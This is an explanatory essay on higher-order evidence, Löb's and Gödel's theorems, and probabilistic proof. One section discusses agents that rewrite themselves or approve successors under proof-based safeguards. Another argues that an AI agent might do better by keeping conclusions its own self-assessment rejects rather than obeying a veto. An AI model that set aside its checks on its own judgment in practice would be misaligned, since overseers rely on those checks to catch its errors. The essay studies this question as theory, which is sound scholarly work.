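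Christensen therefore defends a principle he calls Independence: when we assess another person's opinion about p to decide whether to change our own, we shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led us to our own opinion. He admits that such principles are vague, because it is unclear how much Alison has to set aside. If she set aside all her logical abilities, she would have nothing left to assess Ben with.

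Warnings like Ben's are unusual evidence, because their relevance depends on who receives them. Christensen imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. If he learns that his pill had a 50% chance of containing the drug, he has good reason to doubt his answer to an algebra problem. But a bystander who solves the same problem and hears the same news about him has no reason to doubt her own answer. Defenders of the view that only reasons count are right that this news is not evidence about algebra.

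### Three responses to a misleading warning

Ben's doubt is misleading, but Alison can't tell. *More hope for conciliationism* describes positions like hers as a puzzle about higher-order evidence, because she seems to ignore part of what she knows whether or not she changes her mind.

Christensen defends the view that the warning defeats Alison's justification, so she should become less confident. Otherwise, anyone could use the Quick Argument to dismiss any critic, and an amateur could use it to dismiss every expert in a field. Even philosophers who generally favour standing firm tend to agree that if you get $43 and an equally reliable friend gets $45, you should become much less confident of $43.

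But the defeat view conflicts with the laws of probability. In another of Christensen's cases, Carmen solves Alison's problem and then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that makes people get such problems wrong 20% of the time. Christensen thinks she should be about 80% confident of her conclusion. Yet she is still almost certain that both premises are true, and a conclusion can't be less probable than the conjunction of the premises that entail it. He accepts that Carmen has to violate one requirement of rationality to satisfy another.

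Kelly attacks a simple version of the defeat view, the Equal Weight View, on which equally reliable people who disagree should move to the midpoint between their opinions. Suppose the evidence supports 30% confidence in a hypothesis, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. After sharing their opinions, they settle on 80%. It is hard to believe that their similar mistakes make 80% reasonable. Christensen agrees that it isn't reasonable, but replies that they responded properly to each other's opinions while still misreading the original evidence, and that both matter.

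Others hold the "right reasons" view, on which Alison should stay confident because her argument is good. Kelly took this view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006). It is attractive because Ben's reasons for disagreeing include nothing that Alison hasn't already taken into account. If she also gave weight to his opinion, she would seem to be counting the same considerations twice.

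Michael Titelbaum reaches the same verdict with a different argument. As Agolli (2026) explains in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Titelbaum holds that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. If the premises support Alison's conclusion, it would be irrational for her to believe that they don't, whatever Ben thinks. She should therefore reject the doubt and keep her conclusion.

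Kelly later gave up his version because of cases like this one. A mathematician working alone finds a correct proof of a famous conjecture and becomes practically certain that it is true. She shows the proof to four colleagues, who each independently judge it faulty, and eventually the whole profession does too. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain, even though her proof is correct.

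Suppose a mathematician's own checking leaves her 99% confident in her proof, and that each colleague would reject a faulty proof 95% of the time and a correct one 5% of the time. If she treats their verdicts as independent evidence, her confidence should fall to about 84% after one rejection, 22% after two, and less than 0.1% after four. A defender of right reasons has to tell her to ignore these rejections. That advice doesn't help her find out whether her proof is correct, and a colleague with a faulty proof could follow it just as sincerely. Kelly later defended the Total Evidence View, on which the original evidence and people's opinions about it both count.

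Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson separate the two questions, an approach called level-splitting. The premises can still justify Alison's conclusion about the party, while Ben's doubt justifies her in believing that her reasoning was faulty. This is appealing because each belief depends on the evidence that bears on it. The premises are about who went to the party, and Ben's record is about how well Alison reasons.

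The drawback is that Alison may believe something while also believing that she isn't justified in believing it. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, and it sounds absurd when someone says it aloud. It also seems to bring back the Quick Argument. If Alison believes both that her conclusion is true and that her evidence doesn't support it, she can infer that her evidence is misleading on this occasion, and so dismiss the warning. Christensen defends defeat, but he thinks akrasia may be permissible and even required in some situations.

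According to Agolli, Lasonen-Aarnio replies that a belief can be justified even if the person who keeps it is open to criticism. Someone who sticks to a belief despite a credible warning shows a disposition to ignore such warnings. Since the warnings are usually right, she would do better with a disposition to defer to them. It would be better still to ignore only the misleading ones, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks humans can't normally do this. For example, a climber who double-checked her equipment only when she had made a mistake would have to be sensitive to a mistake she hadn't noticed.

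This reply and the defeat view both imply that Alison would do better to be someone who takes Ben's doubt seriously. They mainly disagree about whether the belief she would give up was still justified. In practice, she can also go through the argument again with Ben, and one of them will probably find the mistake.

### An agent that overrules its own assessment

Agolli argues that an AI agent could have the disposition that Lasonen-Aarnio thinks humans lack. He imagines an agent that examines a software library and correctly concludes that it has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify an error. The agent's self-assessment, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion anyway. Agolli thinks that a veto, a rule that withdraws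 any conclusion the self-assessment rejects, could make the agent worse, even though it seems natural to build one in.

In his worked example, an agent receives warnings about 1,000 of its conclusions, and nine in ten are accurate, so it reasoned badly in 900 cases and well in 100. Keeping a well-reasoned conclusion earns one point, keeping a badly reasoned one loses a point, and giving one up scores zero. The agent scores 0 if it gives up every conclusion and −800 if it keeps them all. An agent with no other information should therefore defer to the warnings.

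Now suppose that the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95% of the well-reasoned cases and 5% of the others. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 good conclusions and 45 bad ones, and scores +50. The self-assessment has no access to this signal, but has some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed step. Agolli supposes that the cases divide up like this:

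| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Well reasoned | Badly reasoned | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Approves | 38 | 1 | Keeps |
| Present | Rejects | 57 | 44 | Keeps |
| Absent | Approves | 2 | 19 | Gives up |
| Absent | Rejects | 3 | 836 | Gives up |

A self-assessment can be highly accurate overall and still be wrong in most of the cases where it would make a difference. Here it is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But the veto would change what the agent does only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. The veto would reduce the score from 50 to 37.

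The result depends on the numbers, as Agolli acknowledges. Using the signal is better than giving everything up only if the signal is more than (1 − π)w ÷ πv times as likely in good cases as in bad ones, where π is the proportion of warned conclusions that are well reasoned, v is the gain from keeping a good one and w is the loss from keeping a bad one. In the example this threshold is 9, and the signal is 19 times as likely. If 99% of warnings were accurate, the threshold would be 99, and the agent should defer. The case against the veto is easier to overturn. With the figures in the table, the veto becomes the better rule once the loss from a bad conclusion is more than about 1.3 times the gain from a good one.

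Even when the agent should keep a conclusion, its self-assessment can be useful. Among the conclusions it keeps, 44 of the 101 with an adverse self-assessment are bad, compared with 1 of the 39 with a favourable one. If checking a conclusion before reporting it carries a penalty of 0.2 points, only those with an adverse self-assessment are worth checking. Agolli concludes that an adverse self-assessment should prompt further scrutiny, and should force the agent to withdraw a conclusion only if there is evidence that this improves its results. He also warns against simply training an agent's conclusions and self-assessments to agree, because the agent might learn to approve whatever it keeps.

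Nobody has yet shown that any AI system works like the agent in the example. Two empirical premises remain untested. The first is that after a credible warning, an agent decides which conclusions to keep by using a signal that tracks how well it reasoned. The second is that when the agent assesses itself, it can't use this signal and has no evidence of how well its decisions to keep conclusions turn out.

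Agolli cites some suggestive experiments. Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's internal states to separate right answers from wrong ones. On one set of questions it scored 0.85, while the model scored 0.74 when asked to judge the answers itself, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's internal confidence predicted whether it would change its answer after contrary advice. But these experiments measured whether answers were correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. Agolli proposes tests that would vary correctness and the quality of reasoning separately, and would alter the internal signal directly to see whether the agent's decisions change while its self-assessment stays the same.

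He adds that the conflict would disappear if the self-assessment included a record of how the agent's decisions had turned out. The record would show that 95 of every 140 conclusions the agent keeps after a warning are well reasoned, so keeping a conclusion would be evidence in its favour. As long as someone had compiled the record by comparing the agent's decisions with the facts, this would not repeat Roxanne's mistake with her fuel gauge. The agent's output would be informative because the self-assessment, like the manager with her clerk's slip, has access to only some of what produced it.

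## Whether a reasoner can prove that its own conclusions are true

In formal logic, a reasoner that relies on itself can't necessarily prove that it is reliable. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of ordinary strength cannot prove even its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved that such a system can't derive the linking premise for a statement (that if the system proves the statement, the statement is true) unless it can already prove the statement. People who complain that Descartes's proof of his own reliability is circular tend to assume that a reasoner that already relies on itself can easily conclude that it is reliable, even if nobody else learns anything from this.

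### Provability as a statement about numbers

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a formal system for the whole numbers. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every property that its language can express. By this axiom, if zero has the property, and the number after any number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it.

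PA has no symbols for proofs, so Gödel represented them as numbers. If we give every symbol a two-digit code, a proof becomes one long number. A program can then decide by arithmetic whether a given number codes a proof of a given formula, much as it can decide whether 7 divides 5,278. PA can express this arithmetic, so it has a formula meaning "some number codes a proof of p", which logicians abbreviate as □p.

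We write ⊢ p for the fact that PA proves p, which we observe from outside PA. The formula □p expresses the claim that PA proves p in PA's own language, and PA may or may not prove this formula. If ⊥ stands for "0 = 1", the formula ¬□⊥ expresses PA's consistency. The linking premise for a conclusion p is □p → p. The set of these conditionals, one for each sentence p, is the soundness schema, which logicians call a reflection principle. They need a set because, as Alfred Tarski showed, PA can't define truth for its own sentences, so no single sentence of PA means "everything PA proves is true".

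### Löb's theorem, line by line

Both theorems hold for any system that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list.

- Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if the system is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥.
- Löb's theorem: if ⊢ □p → p, then ⊢ p.

Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H is provable if it is equivalent to □H, the statement that H is provable, and Löb answered that it is. Since H is equivalent to □H, the system proves □H → H, and Löb's theorem then implies that it proves H.

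Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where p is ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses the system's consistency. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof relies on three conditions:

- Necessitation: if ⊢ p, then ⊢ □p. A proof of p has a code number, and the system can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of p.
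- Axiom K: ⊢ □(p → q) → (□p → □q). We can join a proof of p → q to a proof of p and add q by modus ponens.
- Axiom 4: ⊢ □p → □□p. The system can carry out the reasoning behind necessitation for itself.

It also relies on a technique of Gödel's that gives, for any p, a sentence ψ such that ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → p). In English, ψ means roughly "if this sentence is provable, then p". Instead of the word "this", ψ contains a number from which the system can calculate ψ's own code.

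Now suppose that ⊢ □p → p. The system can prove each of these lines:

1. ψ → (□ψ → p), by the construction of ψ
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → p)), from line 1 by necessitation
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → p), from line 2 by axiom K
4. □(□ψ → p) → (□□ψ → □p), by axiom K
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □p), from lines 3 and 4
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by axiom 4
7. □ψ → □p, from lines 5 and 6
8. □p → p, by our supposition
9. □ψ → p, from lines 7 and 8
10. ψ, from line 9 by the construction of ψ
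11. □ψ, from line 10 by necessitation
12. p, from lines 9 and 11

The supposition enters only at line 8, and nothing in the argument depends on what p is about.

Little of it depends on arithmetic either. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers often model knowledge and belief with logics that contain the three conditions, reading □p as "the agent knows p" or "the agent believes p". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard versions of these logics become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences like ψ. The knowledge logics S4 and S5 have □p → p as an axiom for every p, since nobody can know a falsehood, so Löb's argument proves every p. The belief logic KD45 instead has the weaker axiom ¬□⊥, which says that the agent doesn't believe contradictions. This is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so Löb's argument proves ⊥, a contradiction.

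### A proof in hand and a report of a proof

A system that proves p also proves □p → p ("if this system proves p, then p"), because a conditional with a true second half is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of ordinary strength can prove □p → p only in these cases, where the conditional isn't needed to establish p. For example, Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove that if it proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5. PA refutes 2 + 2 = 5, so that conditional would let it prove that it never proves 2 + 2 = 5, and therefore that it is consistent.

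For any particular number n, however, PA can prove "if n codes a proof of p, then p". If n does code such a proof, PA can prove p, and the conditional follows. If n does not, PA can verify this by calculation, and the conditional follows because its first half is false. Gödel suggested this principle in 1938. It allows the system to accept p from a certificate, such as a complete proof, but never from an output that only reports that a proof exists.

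In general, then, a system can't prove deductively that its own conclusions are true, but a stronger system can sometimes prove it. The usual axioms of set theory (ZFC) are strong enough to define truth for sentences about whole numbers. ZFC can then prove that PA's axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth, so PA is sound by the same induction on the length of proofs used for the small propositional system. PA in turn proves the consistency of any system that uses only finitely many of PA's axioms. But someone who doubts PA is unlikely to be reassured by a proof in ZFC, which assumes far more, and ZFC can't prove its own soundness either.

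### Agents that act only on proof

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that this is a problem for a machine that acts only when it has proved that it should. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver 2013) adapts several of their cases. Suppose machine M may perform a certain action once it has proved a sentence A. To save time, M builds an assistant that reasons in exactly the same system, and the assistant reports a proof of A. M can now prove □A, but it can't infer A from this without □A → A. It has to check every line of the assistant's proof, although anyone could predict the result. M is in the same position as the manager with the clerk's slip, except that no amount of information about how the assistant works would help.

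M can't rely on itself either. It may have a short proof that a certain procedure would generate a proof of A, even though that proof would be too long for any computer to write out. Its programmers could fix this by letting it act on a proof of □A ("A is provable") as well as on a proof of A. But M might then prove "A or □A" without proving either one, and it would again be unable to act.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were more interested in machines that build or become other machines that act. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give a simple model in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that nobody fully trusts. The component may suggest another action if it supplies a proof, in some theory T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent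 checks the proof and takes the default if the proof is faulty. From outside, we can see that the agent does at least as well as its default if everything T proves is true.

The agent now considers rewriting itself as an agent of the same design that checks proofs in a theory T′. To approve the change, it has to repeat our argument within T, so T must prove that whatever T′ proves about the value of actions is true. If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem makes this impossible unless T already proves that the new default is the worst possible policy.

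The agent can approve a successor with a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, and so on. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify an eighth rewrite by this argument, even if it is harmless.

Letting an agent trust successors that use its own theory can be worse than holding it to a stricter standard of proof. Fallenstein and Soares show this with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button or remain unchanged until the next moment. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. The same argument is available at every later moment,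 so the agent never presses the button. An agent that relies on ZFC alone can't complete the argument, so it presses the button.

Fallenstein found a partial solution, an infinite sequence of sound theories in which the chain of proofs need not end. Each theory proves that the next one's conclusions are true for a restricted class of claims. These claims have the form "for every number of steps, a condition that a computer can check holds up to that step". If the environment is computable, one example is that, for every t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t. Such claims seem to cover much of what a designer would want to guarantee, but there was still no fully satisfactory solution when Fallenstein and Soares wrote.

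They also find the obstacle in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself only when it has proved that doing so is better than not doing so. Such a machine can't prove that a successor with the same theory is consistent. It even has trouble proving that a change is better than the alternative, because an inconsistent machine can "prove" that any policy is good and might pick the best one by luck.

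It is unclear how much this matters for actual machines. Fallenstein and Soares accept, in an abstract printed in MIRI's *New report*, that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs. They studied proof because it was the best available formal model of reasoning about a successor whose actions one can't predict in detail. Löb's theorem does not apply directly to probabilistic reasoning. Even so, in *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) needed what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good to obtain one of their first results for agents that maximise expected utility.

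### Adding the soundness schema as an axiom

If PA can't prove its soundness schema, we can add the schema as axioms and call the result PA₁. If PA is sound, so is PA₁. But the new axioms concern only proofs in PA, so PA₁ can prove the soundness schema for PA but not its own. We can repeat this step to get PA₂ and PA₃, but we never reach a system that proves its own soundness schema.

Using self-reference, we can write down a system whose axioms include its own soundness schema. That system proves each instance of the schema in one line, so by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence. The axiomatic answer therefore has a limit too. We can assume that our memory or our senses are reliable without contradicting ourselves, but an ordinary formal system can't consistently include its own complete soundness, even as an axiom.

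The weakest common choice for the added axiom is consistency, ¬□⊥. If a consistent system proves that every number has some property that a computer can check, then every number does have it. If 412, for example, lacked the property, the system could verify this by calculation, and it would be inconsistent. Consistency doesn't guarantee that more complicated claims are true. By Gödel's theorem, if PA is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The soundness schema rules out such errors. A stronger version of the schema, called uniform reflection, lets us infer that every number has a property if the system proves each case separately.

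In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens when such additions are repeated. After PA₁, PA₂ and so on, we can combine all their axioms into one system and continue from there. Turing showed that every true claim of the kind "all numbers pass this computer check" becomes provable one step after the first such combination, even if each step adds only the claim that the system so far is consistent. In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved that repeating uniform reflection far enough yields every truth of arithmetic.

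Even so, trust alone can't produce unlimited knowledge. To write down the axioms of a combined system, we need a program that lists them, and different programs for the same stage can lead to different theorems. Turing chose the program to suit the claim being proved, so that it describes the intended stage only if the claim is true. We therefore can't know that the program describes that stage unless we already know that the claim is true.

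Philosophers also disagree about whether people who accept a system's principles should accept that the system is sound. Feferman thought they should. A mathematician who will assert any theorem of Peano arithmetic when she sees the proof, but won't agree that its theorems are true, seems to accept less than she should. Others deny that she is committed to this, since an author can stand by every sentence of a long book and still expect the book to contain a mistake. Walter Dean argued in 2015 that such a commitment would rule out some coherent positions. For example, someone might hold that the only legitimate reasoning about numbers is the elementary kind captured by primitive recursive arithmetic. She accepts each theorem of that system, but the system can't prove its own soundness, so by her own standards she has no right to accept that soundness.

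Dean's case seems strong enough to show that PA's soundness is an addition to what a mathematician already believes rather than implicit in it. It doesn't show that the addition is unreasonable. Nobody has found a contradiction in PA in nearly a century, and Wright would allow her to trust its soundness if any attempt to justify it relied on something no more secure, though neither of these is a proof in PA.

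### Weaver's assertibility

Weaver replaces truth with a weaker notion, assertibility. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. He adds a symbol for assertibility to arithmetic, with axioms that allow the step from p to "p is assertible" but not the step back. He uses intuitionistic logic for sentences containing the symbol.

Allowing the missing step, from "A is assertible" to A, would lead to a contradiction. Consider a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is assertible, by the step that Weaver allows, and also not assertible, by the definition of L. So L is false. If we could infer L from "L is assertible", it would follow that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L, the sentence we just refuted.

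The enlarged system can prove, by induction on the length of a proof, that all its theorems are assertible. One added axiom is that the basic axioms are assertible, and another is that whatever follows by modus ponens from assertible sentences is assertible. This is the usual soundness proof with "assertible" in place of "true", carried out within the system.

To use the theorem, Weaver gives the machine M a rule that any action permitted by a proof of A is also permitted by a proof that A is assertible. When the assistant reports a proof of A, M infers that A is assertible and acts. M can also act on "A or □A", because A and □A each imply that A is assertible. M still can't conclude that A is true. M's designers add the rule from outside, so they need their own reason to think that assertible sentences are safe to act on.

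Weaver proves that a system built on sound arithmetic never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible. But a system built on Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent proves exactly the same endorsement of itself, and also proves that "0 = 1" is assertible.

Weaver needs a stranger device for a machine that lets its successors act as well as prove theorems. Each agent must prove that its action leads to the goal being assertible, with the word "assertible" repeated one more time than for its successor. Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, but he avoids a contradiction by leaving the numbers of repetitions unspecified. He suggests thinking of the first as some very large number and admits that the system is nonstandard. The device is reminiscent of the agent with seven rewrites.

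### Artemov's case-by-case proofs

Sergei Artemov thinks logicians have misread Gödel's theorem. The formula ¬□⊥ makes one claim about all numbers at once. But according to *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2024), David Hilbert, who first called for consistency proofs, treated consistency as a series of claims, one for each derivation D, that D contains no contradiction. To prove such a series, Artemov requires a selector, which is a procedure that takes any D and returns a proof in PA that D contains no contradiction, and a proof in PA that the selector always works.

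The selector first calculates how complex the formulas in D are. PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, though not for all its sentences at once, so the selector uses a definition that covers the formulas in D. It then proves that each axiom in D is true in this sense, that each step preserves truth, and that "0 = 1" is not true. So "0 = 1" does not occur in D. No single definition would cover every derivation, which is why Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out this method.

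Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, concludes that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves its own consistency in Hilbert's sense. He argues that mathematicians use selectors all the time. For example, a textbook shows that every formula implies its own double negation by giving a recipe that produces a derivation for whatever formula we choose. If such recipes did not count as proofs, we would have to admit that PA can't prove this law either.

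But a much simpler selector also works. It checks the last line of D. If that line is not "0 = 1", the selector outputs the calculation that confirms this. If it is "0 = 1", then PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that D contains no contradiction, so the selector outputs a proof of this that uses D itself. PA can verify that this selector never fails, and so can any other system of ordinary strength, consistent or not. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows why. In the cases that matter here, a theory T can prove the consistency of a theory W by a selector exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T, this condition always holds. When W is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA does not meet the condition, so it can't prove W's consistency by a selector, even though W is only one step stronger than PA.

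Artemov describes the simple selector himself and rejects it as a trick. He requires the formal proof to come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency, as the one based on truth definitions does. He points out that defenders of the usual reading of Gödel's theorem need a similar judgement. J. Barkley Rosser devised an artificial formula that PA can prove and that is true exactly when PA is consistent. The defenders have to exclude this formula on the ground that it doesn't really express consistency.

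This is a fair reply about what consistency means, a question Gadsby leaves open, but it offers a doubter little reassurance. PA proves that for every D there is a proof in PA that D is harmless. To conclude from this that every D is harmless, we have to trust what PA proves, which is the linking premise again. For a particular D, we can avoid the premise by reading the selector's proof, but we could have learned the same thing by reading the last line of D.

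### Systems too weak for Gödel's theorem

Dan Willard looked for systems so weak that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) and *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013), he studies systems with an axiom stating that the system itself is consistent. Such an axiom would cause a contradiction in PA, but Willard found systems in which it doesn't.

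One group of systems that prove their own consistency can prove that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two numbers have a product. Without multiplication, these systems can't show that numbers as large as the codes of long proofs exist, so the argument behind Gödel's theorem fails. They prove their consistency only for a restricted method of proof called semantic tableaux, which breaks a formula into its parts and doesn't build on earlier results by modus ponens. A few systems prove their consistency for ordinary proofs, but they can't prove that every number has a successor. Results by Pudlák, Solovay, Nelson, Wilkie and Paris show that natural systems that can prove every number has a successor can't also prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs. *A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (2019) reaches a similar goal by a different construction.

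This is a serious limitation, since a reasoner that can't multiply freely can't do much mathematics. The system also "proves" its consistency by citing an axiom, so this is the axiomatic answer in a form free of contradiction. Willard finds it perplexing how people could motivate themselves to think at all without at least tentatively presuming that their thinking is consistent.

### Is it only the problem of induction?

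*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that none of these repairs is necessary. It holds that a formal system is only a set of symbols and rules, and that the truth of its theorems depends on what the symbols refer to, which the rules can't determine. For example, an agent that reasons about chess without knowing about castling will draw false conclusions even if its logic is valid. The essay concludes that no agent can establish from first principles that its reasoning fits the world. Hume reached that conclusion about induction, and the essay treats Löb's theorem as a roundabout way of reaching it again. Its remedy is for agents to do what people do, which is to believe with less than complete certainty that their reasoning is sound, test that belief against experience, and apply it to anyone who reasons in the same way.

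A commenter on the essay objected that this belief changes the agent's behavior only if the agent reasons with it. Adding "my logic L is sound" to L gives the agent a stronger logic, which can prove that L is sound but not that it is sound itself. The essay's author replied that the agent only needs to trust other agents' proofs in L, and need not worry about the extra belief. That would be enough for the manager who delegates sums, but not for an agent that wants a successor as capable as itself, because the successor would need the extra belief too.

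Löb's theorem, like Hume's problem of induction, means that a reasoner has to rely on something it hasn't established. But a reasoner can assume without contradiction that the future will resemble the past, whereas an ordinary system can't consistently assume its own soundness. Löb's theorem also allows a stronger system to prove a weaker one sound, while Hume's problem applies to everyone who reasons from experience, however strong their logic.

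### What a proof of one's own soundness would be worth

An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so it proves that it is consistent and sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system containing PA cannot prove its own consistency. If a system containing PA did prove its own consistency formula, the proof would be conclusive evidence that the system is inconsistent.

The declaration of consistency in Willard's systems is merely uninformative. The designer put it among the axioms, and anyone could add the same declaration to a system with false or contradictory axioms. Roxanne's fuel gauge likewise agreed with itself whether or not it worked. Weaver's endorsement has the same defect, as his own example shows.

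Artemov answers that the objection mistakes the purpose of such a proof. The mathematical argument that no derivation ends in a contradiction is what should convince us, and it would fail if the system were inconsistent. Formalising that argument in PA is a separate step, which confirms that it uses no assumption from outside PA. Self-proof is therefore useful to someone who already accepts PA, because it shows her that she can follow the argument without accepting anything more. But it gives no reason to accept PA, because a person who doubted PA's induction axioms would doubt them in the argument too.

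A consistency proof can help a doubter if it relies only on things she doesn't doubt, and it need not come from a system that is stronger in every respect. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen used very elementary arithmetic and one further principle to prove that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. The principle says that a certain infinite ordering contains no endless descent. PA can prove this for the part of the ordering below any given point, but not for the whole ordering. Gentzen didn't need PA's induction axioms for complicated properties. Someone who doubts those axioms but finds his principle clear therefore has a reason to trust PA that she could not have got from PA itself.

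## Whether deductive support can fall short of proof

Anyone who accepts Gentzen's principle can conclude that PA never proves a contradiction, not merely that it seldom does. Deduction can also support a conclusion without making it certain. For example, the Miller–Rabin primality test, the full form of Rabin's test, can give a wrong answer, but a theorem, rather than experience, establishes its error rate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, is attempting the more ambitious task of reaching revisable estimates by deduction where nothing is random.

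### A test that composite numbers can pass

To test an odd number n, we halve n − 1 until we reach an odd number d. We pick a random number a below n, divide a^d by n and keep the remainder. We then square the latest remainder, divide by n and keep the new remainder, repeating this step one time fewer than we halved. The number n passes if the first remainder is 1 or if any remainder is n − 1.

For n = 25, halving 24 three times gives 3, so we square twice. If a is 2, the remainders are 8, 14 and 21, so 25 fails. If a is 7, the first two remainders are 18 and 24, so 25 passes even though it is composite.

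Every prime passes the test. If n is prime, Fermat's little theorem implies that one more squaring would leave a remainder of 1. The only remainders whose squares leave 1 are then 1 and n − 1, so if we work backwards from that final 1, we either meet n − 1 or find 1 all the way to the start.

A failure proves that the number is composite, and anyone can confirm it by repeating the calculation, but a pass is only evidence that it is prime. For example, 25 passes for four of the 24 possible choices (1, 7, 18 and 24). Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, cites Rabin's proof that any given composite number passes for at most a quarter of the choices, a sharper bound than the half that Halpern and Pucella used. A composite number therefore passes k independent random rounds with probability at most 1 in 4^k.

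About one in 355 odd numbers of 1,024 binary digits (just over 300 decimal digits) is prime, so the odds are 354 to 1 that a random one is composite. A prime is certain to pass 20 rounds, while a composite number has a chance of at most 1 in 4²⁰, or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. If the number passes, then by Bayes' rule the odds that it is composite fall to at most 354 ÷ 1.1 trillion, or about 3 in 10 billion. Someone who began with odds of a billion to one that it was composite would still put them at about 1 in 1,100, but passing ten more rounds would reduce them to less than one in a billion.

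Nobody had to observe the test's errors to get these figures. By Laplace's rule, someone who knew only the test's track record would need to see about 3 billion correct verdicts in a row to be as confident.

Easwaran nevertheless calls this an inductive argument for a mathematical claim. He warns against calling the number "a probable prime", as if the test had proved that it has some special property. The number is either prime or not, and the test adds only the historical fact that it passed. The last step, from the number's passing to its being prime, does seem inductive. But the premise linking the two comes from a theorem, so a deductive ground can yield a probability.

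The theorem counts the choices that let a composite number through. It doesn't guarantee that a computer picks among them fairly. With a faulty generator that always returned 7, the test would pass 25 every time. So the tester also needs an empirical premise about her source of random numbers. Easwaran doesn't require perfect physical randomness. He thinks she can rationally rely on the last digits of her computer's clock if she has no reason to expect them to favour a pass, even if they later turn out to be biased.

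### Fallis and Easwaran

Mathematicians do not accept twenty passes as a proof. The philosopher Don Fallis looked for an epistemic reason for this and concluded in *Response to "What is the Goal of Proof?"* (2002) that there may be none. In an earlier online discussion, *more on probabilistic proofs*, he wrote that he was inclined to think such results should be publishable in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

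According to Easwaran, Fallis argued that every obvious reason for not counting random tests as proofs would also exclude proofs that mathematicians accept. Deductive proofs don't give complete certainty, since journals sometimes have to withdraw them. They also aren't always more certain than a random test. Mathematicians accepted the classification of the finite simple groups, a proof of about 10,000 pages, although it almost certainly contained some invalid steps. Published proofs also often leave out steps, which is a problem for the reply that a deductive proof is at least certain if nobody made a mistake, whereas a random test can go wrong through bad luck alone. Gödel only sketched the proof of his second incompleteness theorem, and a full version appeared decades later.

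Another objection is that if we can know from a random test that a number is prime, we can also know that a lottery ticket will lose, which many philosophers deny. Easwaran points out that the cases differ because the million-to-one odds against a ticket are the same whether or not it is the winner, while a composite number would almost certainly have failed the test.

He thinks the reason Fallis missed is that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable. A proof is transferable if a competent reader can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps, without trusting the author. A random test doesn't meet this standard. The author can publish her 20 choices and all the calculations, but a large composite number often passes with many choices, so the reader has to trust that she didn't search for 20 of those.

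Agreeing on a fixed list of choices, such as successive digits of pi, would not solve the problem, because an author who needs only one prime from a large set could search the set for a composite number that passes the test with those choices. Readers can run the test again with their own random choices, but Easwaran regards this as repeating an experiment, because the new run has different steps. He offers transferability as a description of what mathematicians require and leaves open whether they should require it.

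Jackson (2009) replies in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that parts of Easwaran's definition don't suit the question, and that random tests are transferable on any definition that does. Fallis accepts that he had overlooked the goals mathematicians share as a community, but argues in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that transferability doesn't explain why they reject probabilistic proofs completely. *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, by D'Alessandro, discusses the further difficulty that some acceptable proofs contain mistakes that other experts can fix. An expert who spots such a mistake can't be convinced by the proof as it stands.

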